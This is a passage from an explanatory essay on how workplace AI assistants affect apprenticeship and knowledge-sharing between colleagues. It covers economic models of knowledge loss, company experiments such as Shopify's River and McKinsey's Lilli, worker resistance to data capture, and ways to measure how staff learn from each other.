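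The assumption that advice is worthless without general knowledge also deserves more doubt than it gets. Because of it, even perfect advice becomes worthless in the model when general knowledge collapses. But the engineer with the failed deployment could correct the setting without understanding why it mattered, and her system would work. If advice keeps some value when nobody understands it, a community could lose most of its general knowledge and still be much better off than the model implies. It would be in trouble mainly when the assistant was wrong or unavailable.

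### One assistant or several

Pooling can also go wrong when the pool includes an assistant's own answers. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one piece of information and repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to, until they all agree. The paper measures how far that shared belief is from the simple average of what everyone knew at the start, which is the best available estimate.

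An AI system then learns from people's beliefs and gives them back a combined answer. In doing so, it can count the same information more than once. If an engineer wrongly tells the assistant that the billing run finishes by noon, the assistant may repeat this to her colleagues. They mention it in their own messages, and the next version of the assistant learns from those messages as if several people had checked it. The problem gets worse the faster the system updates. When its designers don't know exactly who listens to whom, there is a speed above which no way of weighting people's views reliably improves on having no AI.

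Separate assistants for separate subjects avoid much of this. In the model, they improve learning in every setting considered if each learns from the people who know its subject. Replacing them with one general system always makes learning worse on at least one subject. For example, an assistant that gives most weight to engineers will do well on deployments and badly on billing, and giving more weight to the finance department reverses the problem.

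This is an argument for grounded assistants that belong to a department, but the single system in the model is cruder than current ones, which can give more weight to the finance department when a question is about billing. People in the model also receive no new information after the start, so nothing corrects a shared mistake. At work, the next deployment during a billing run would fail, and somebody would find out why.

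### Different losses, different remedies

The models describe four different losses, and each could reach the engineer with the failed deployment in its own way.

| Model | What declines | How it would affect the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Ide | Tacit skill from the best experts | She works for a weaker senior engineer |
| Garicano and Rayo | The return on training beginners | Nobody hires her to learn |
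| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | Shared public knowledge | She fixes the setting, and nobody records the cause |
| Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues | The accuracy of shared beliefs | She and her colleagues all trust the same wrong answer |

Only the first two losses fit the erosion claim, since they involve skill that passes between people at work. Both occur because AI does the beginner's work, whereas the loss in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* occurs because AI gives good advice. A rule that let AI advise people but not do their work would therefore protect apprenticeships but leave the threat to public knowledge in place. Limiting the accuracy of advice would do little to help a junior lawyer who has lost contract reviews to an AI agent.

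The two papers that Acemoglu and Ozdaglar wrote with different colleagues also reach different results about pooling knowledge. Sharing knowledge more widely always helps in the first, but putting everything into one system makes people worse informed about something in the second. This is because people in the first paper share new findings about a single subject, while the system in the second covers subjects known to different people and learns from beliefs it has already influenced. A company could follow both papers by sharing widely what its staff have found out for themselves, recording who found it, and keeping the assistant's own answers out of the material it learns from.

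## What institutions have tried to keep people learning from each other

Companies have tried changing their AI assistants and the work around them to keep people learning from each other. Researchers and engineers have proposed other changes. Little of the evidence shows what beginners learned as a result.

### Assistants that name a colleague

One of the simplest changes is to have the assistant answer the question and also name someone who knows the subject. McKinsey (2023) described how its internal assistant, Lilli, found five to seven relevant documents, summarised them and could also identify experts in the field. With something similar, the new engineer might have got Marta's name along with the wrong setting. The change is meant to preserve the referral, one of the things lost when an assistant answers in a colleague's place.

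But naming an expert helps only if someone contacts them. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) describes Lilli as reducing juniors' routine reliance on senior staff. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a consultant with a good summary has less reason to call the expert listed below it. An assistant could give her a better reason to call, for example that Marta changed the script last week. It would also have to spread the calls among experts, or the best-known one could become as overloaded as the British laboratory that nearly all the laser builders went to.

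A chatbot can also tell people about each other's work before anyone needs help. *Development of a LLM-Based Organizational Activity Awareness System with Self-Refining Prompts* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes one that asked people how their projects were going and shared the answers as reports. With continued use, people understood the group's projects and fields better. The trial was small, and the researchers call its findings preliminary. Reports like these could keep a group's transactive memory up to date when people talk less, though they don't show who is good at explaining things.

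### Asking where others can see

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has an AI agent called River that writes code and searches company data. In *Learning on the Shop floor* (2026), Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, explains that River works only in public channels on Slack, the company's chat system. When someone messages it privately, it suggests opening a channel instead. Lütke learned to program as an apprentice in Germany by watching experienced people, and wants River to let people across the company learn the same way. In one example, a support engineer watched a colleague get River to find the right log query and did the same the next day.

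The question still goes to the assistant, but colleagues can see it and add what they know. If the new engineer had asked River about her failed deployment, the senior colleague might have seen the thread and warned her about the billing run. Shopify describes a good session similarly, with a second person joining to add a constraint or change the direction. This also fits Chow and colleagues' finding that visible AI use hardly reduced people's willingness to involve a colleague.

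River had 59,918 sessions in 5,170 channels in one 30-day period, but Shopify doesn't report how often a second person joined in. A slightly earlier count had 5,938 employees using River in 4,450 channels, or 1.3 people per channel if each person used only one. Many people must have used several, so the true average is higher, but a lot of sessions probably had little or no audience. Lütke's own channel, where more than 100 people take part, isn't typical.

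Shopify accepted 36% of River's code changes at first and 77% two months later. According to Lütke, the model stayed the same, and the improvement came from employees noticing where River got stuck and writing down the information it lacked. That suggests employees taught River a good deal, but it is less clear whether they taught each other as much, and the company had no comparison group.

Requiring people to use an assistant together may work less well. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap 30 minutes to write a one-page plan. Some pairs used Microsoft's Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet online, talk the plan through and have Copilot draft it from a transcript. They produced far fewer documents than the pairs who used Copilot freely, and their documents were worse.

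However, only 37 of the 165 people the researchers could classify followed the routine. Another 77 couldn't meet their partner online, and 51 met but didn't use Copilot together. The group assigned the routine also worked in the afternoon, while the other group worked in the morning. The researchers graded the documents but didn't test what partners learned from each other, so the experiment is better evidence about the harm a clumsy rule can do than about working together.

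### Time and jobs for teaching

Employers can also schedule pairing, code review or discussions of recent cases. A senior engineer can then bring up the billing run because it nearly caused trouble last month, without waiting for a beginner to ask. Some of the best evidence for protecting this time predates chatbots. The sales agents who had structured meetings with a partner sold 24% more. An hour a week is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, so a firm would roughly break even with a tenth of that gain.

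In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Russinovich and Hanselman of Microsoft propose redesigning junior jobs around teaching. An experienced engineer trained as a "preceptor" would guide three to five juniors on a real product team for at least a year. The juniors would join the preceptor in directing AI agents, looking for faults and reviewing code. The company would accept that the juniors slow the team down at first.

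In the article's example of what they might learn, an AI agent added a short delay to a program that was crashing because parts of it sometimes ran in the wrong order. The delay hid the fault without fixing it. A junior might have accepted the change if the tests passed, but an engineer who understood the system could see why it was wrong. Working on such cases with a senior engineer would give juniors back a part in the senior's work, which most of the surgical trainees lost when the robot arrived.

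The article proposes this scheme but reports no trial of it. Russinovich and Hanselman say teams commonly have about ten juniors to each lead engineer, so assigning three to five juniors to each preceptor would require two to three times as many experienced people for the same number of juniors. A firm could instead hire fewer juniors, but that would shrink the future supply of experts that the scheme is meant to protect.

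Russinovich and Hanselman also suggest that preceptors read juniors' conversations with the assistant. Preceptors would then see the questions juniors no longer ask them, though juniors who know that someone is reading may take their most basic questions elsewhere.

### Trying first and working without AI

The same article proposes a mode for coding assistants that would coach beginners with questions before writing any code. Employers could try a simpler rule, such as having beginners spend 15 minutes on a problem before asking a person or an assistant. Both measures are meant to protect beginners' skills rather than their contact with colleagues. The tutoring chatbot in Turkey largely protected skills, but people under pressure at work may not put up with one. The 15-minute rule should have exceptions for urgent problems, such as a fault that stops customers from paying.

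Periodic work without AI is meant to keep existing skills from fading. The Polish endoscopists did something similar without planning to, as they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it arrived. If AI caused them to find fewer adenomas unaided, that much practice didn't prevent the decline, so one day a week without AI may not do much.

More feedback might help, because someone who misses an adenoma usually has no way of knowing. Staff could work alone first and then have the AI check the result. They will rarely get practice with unusual failures in ordinary work, so employers would have to stage some.

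### Why an expert would teach a machine

Many of these measures depend on experts being willing to share their knowledge where an assistant can also learn it. Sharing takes time, and a study described by NYU Stern found that experts often have to help build AI tools on top of demanding workloads. It may also make them easier to replace.

Workers have resisted when employers simply took the data. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would record employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 people signed a petition, and that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Meta suspended the programme after a leak exposed the data across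 the company.

Others resist quietly. Caixin Global (2026) describes a Chinese tool that rewrites employees' documents, replacing the main insights with "correct but useless nonsense". The tool attracted more than four million views, though most viewers may never have used it. The rewritten documents would mislead a beginner as well as an AI assistant.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that a model can infer the tacit rules an expert follows from examples of their decisions, and that novices can benefit. This could spread skills that experts can't explain, but it also means that experts may not be able to protect their knowledge by keeping quiet if their company has good enough records of their decisions.

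In July 2026, a large consulting firm began a registered trial to test whether its experts are more willing to share their knowledge when they get credit for it (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026, *Creating AI Coworkers*). The firm planned to invite about 5,000 employees in roughly 300 teams to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge. In half the teams, it offers creators recognition, better promotion prospects and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. The other teams aren't told about these rewards.

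The firm also tells half of the employees that it may combine similar agents. It tells the other half that it won't, so they will be competing to create the best one. The main outcome is whether employees sign up. They also say whether their decision would depend on how many similar colleagues signed up. Marta might prefer not to create an agent but agree once three others who know the deployment system have created theirs, since her refusal would then protect very little. All four could end up sharing what they know even if each would have preferred that nobody did.

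Cullen and Perez-Truglia have not yet published results. They expected only 10 to 20% of employees (500 to 1,000 people) to answer, and those who do may be more interested in AI than the rest. The trial offers all the rewards together, so it can't show which matters most. It measures whether experts teach a machine, but beginners may gain little from that if the experts then spend less time with them.

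### Who owns what a worker knows

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) surveyed 1,039 full-time workers in the United States to test how people react when they learn that records of their work can train AI. More than 80% said they knew things their employer had never recorded, such as how to deal with clients. A randomly chosen group then watched a two-minute video explaining that AI can learn from workplace records, while the rest watched a similar video without that information.

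The first group scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share their knowledge, for instance by documenting their work or demonstrating their skills. The index measured only stated intentions. A later version of the study, summarised in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, measured a real choice. The researchers offered 971 people $10 for their past survey data. Among those who had seen the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. A similar question in the first version produced a difference of only about 3%, perhaps because the later video mentioned people's own survey answers. Refusing to sell survey data is also much easier than refusing a manager's request to document a process.

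In the paper's economic model, withholding knowledge can be rational because what a worker reveals this year can train an AI that weakens her position in next year's pay negotiations. If everyone holds back, output falls and the AI is worse. Under some conditions even the firm loses, and it would do better to promise not to train AI on its workers' data.

Among workers who had seen the explanation, 70% supported a right to sell their own work data. But in the model, individual ownership can leave workers worse off than if there were no AI. Suppose two workers with the same skills each produce 100 and split it equally with the firm, so each earns 50. An AI trained on either worker's data can produce 60 in a vacant job. Each worker then adds only 40 to what the firm could get without her, and earns half of that, 20. Refusing to sell her data wouldn't help, because the firm can use the other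 worker's.

If the two bargain together, the firm needs an agreement to get either their work or their data. The table also shows what happens if the AI does the job better than they do.

| AI's output in one job | Pay per worker, bargaining separately | Pay per worker, bargaining together |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 50 |
| 120 | 0 | 60 |

This example assumes that the two workers' knowledge is interchangeable. If only Marta understands the deployment script, nobody else's data can replace hers, and she could get as much by bargaining alone as the pair get together. Individual ownership may therefore be enough for workers with rare knowledge, while those with common skills need to bargain as a group. Cullen and colleagues also leave out disagreements within the group, which would be likely if some members knew much more than others.

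Some unions already negotiate over AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, under which studios can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of performers. Many office workers have no union to negotiate similar terms. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) proposes nine policy changes, including intellectual property protection for workers' expertise.

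Ownership rights would mean little if nobody could tell who had contributed what. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* describes a support worker who replaces an AI assistant's reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. As long as the company keeps this as a separate example with her name on it, it can credit her, delete it or let her take a version without customer details. Once it trains a model on the example, it can no longer reliably separate her contribution. The article proposes recording authorship from the start, storing transferable advice separately and agreeing on what happens when someone leaves. Xerox was already recording authorship in the 1990s, when it put technicians' names on the repair tips they wrote.

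Shopify's approach could run into the same problem. The company searches River's public conversations for ways to improve the agent, so the channels that let beginners watch experts also record the experts' methods. If employees came to fear being replaced, they might stop sharing their best advice there.

### What to measure before and after

An employer can best tell whether routing has weakened its knowledge network by measuring the network before introducing the assistant. It could then give the assistant to teams in random order and compare those teams with the ones still waiting.

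To find out who asks whom, an employer could have staff name the colleagues they went to for help in the past two weeks, and the colleagues they would go to for each of several real problems. Comparing the second list with who has solved such problems would show whether staff are right about who knows what. Message logs are less useful, because they miss conversations in person and don't show how much help someone gave. The employer should see only team totals, or staff may see the survey as more surveillance.

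Staff could also note whether each exchange taught them something they hadn't asked about. If a third of routine exchanges and two-thirds of hard ones did, *r* would be about a half. In the worked example in the first section, the assistant would then reduce the beginner's learning from colleagues by about half. This estimate is better than a guess, but it is crude because one warning can be more useful than ten others.

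Measuring unaided performance requires supervised tests. Newcomers could do a few realistic tasks without AI when they start, then different tasks of similar difficulty six and twelve months later. Their results with the assistant should be recorded separately, because those results can improve even if unaided performance doesn't.

Measuring time to independence also requires two dates, the first when a newcomer can handle live cases with the assistant but without a senior's approval, and the second when she can handle them without either. The first will probably come sooner after routing. If the second comes later than it did before routing, the assistant is helping her work but slowing the growth of her own skill.

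Finally, the employer could list rare but serious failures and use drills to count how many people can fix each one without AI. If three people can, and each is reachable 70% of the time, there is about a 3% chance that none is reachable when the failure happens. If only one can, the chance is 30%. Daily output would look the same in both cases. The count should include only people who have fixed the failure in a recent drill, since some people on the emergency contact list may have been relying on the assistant.
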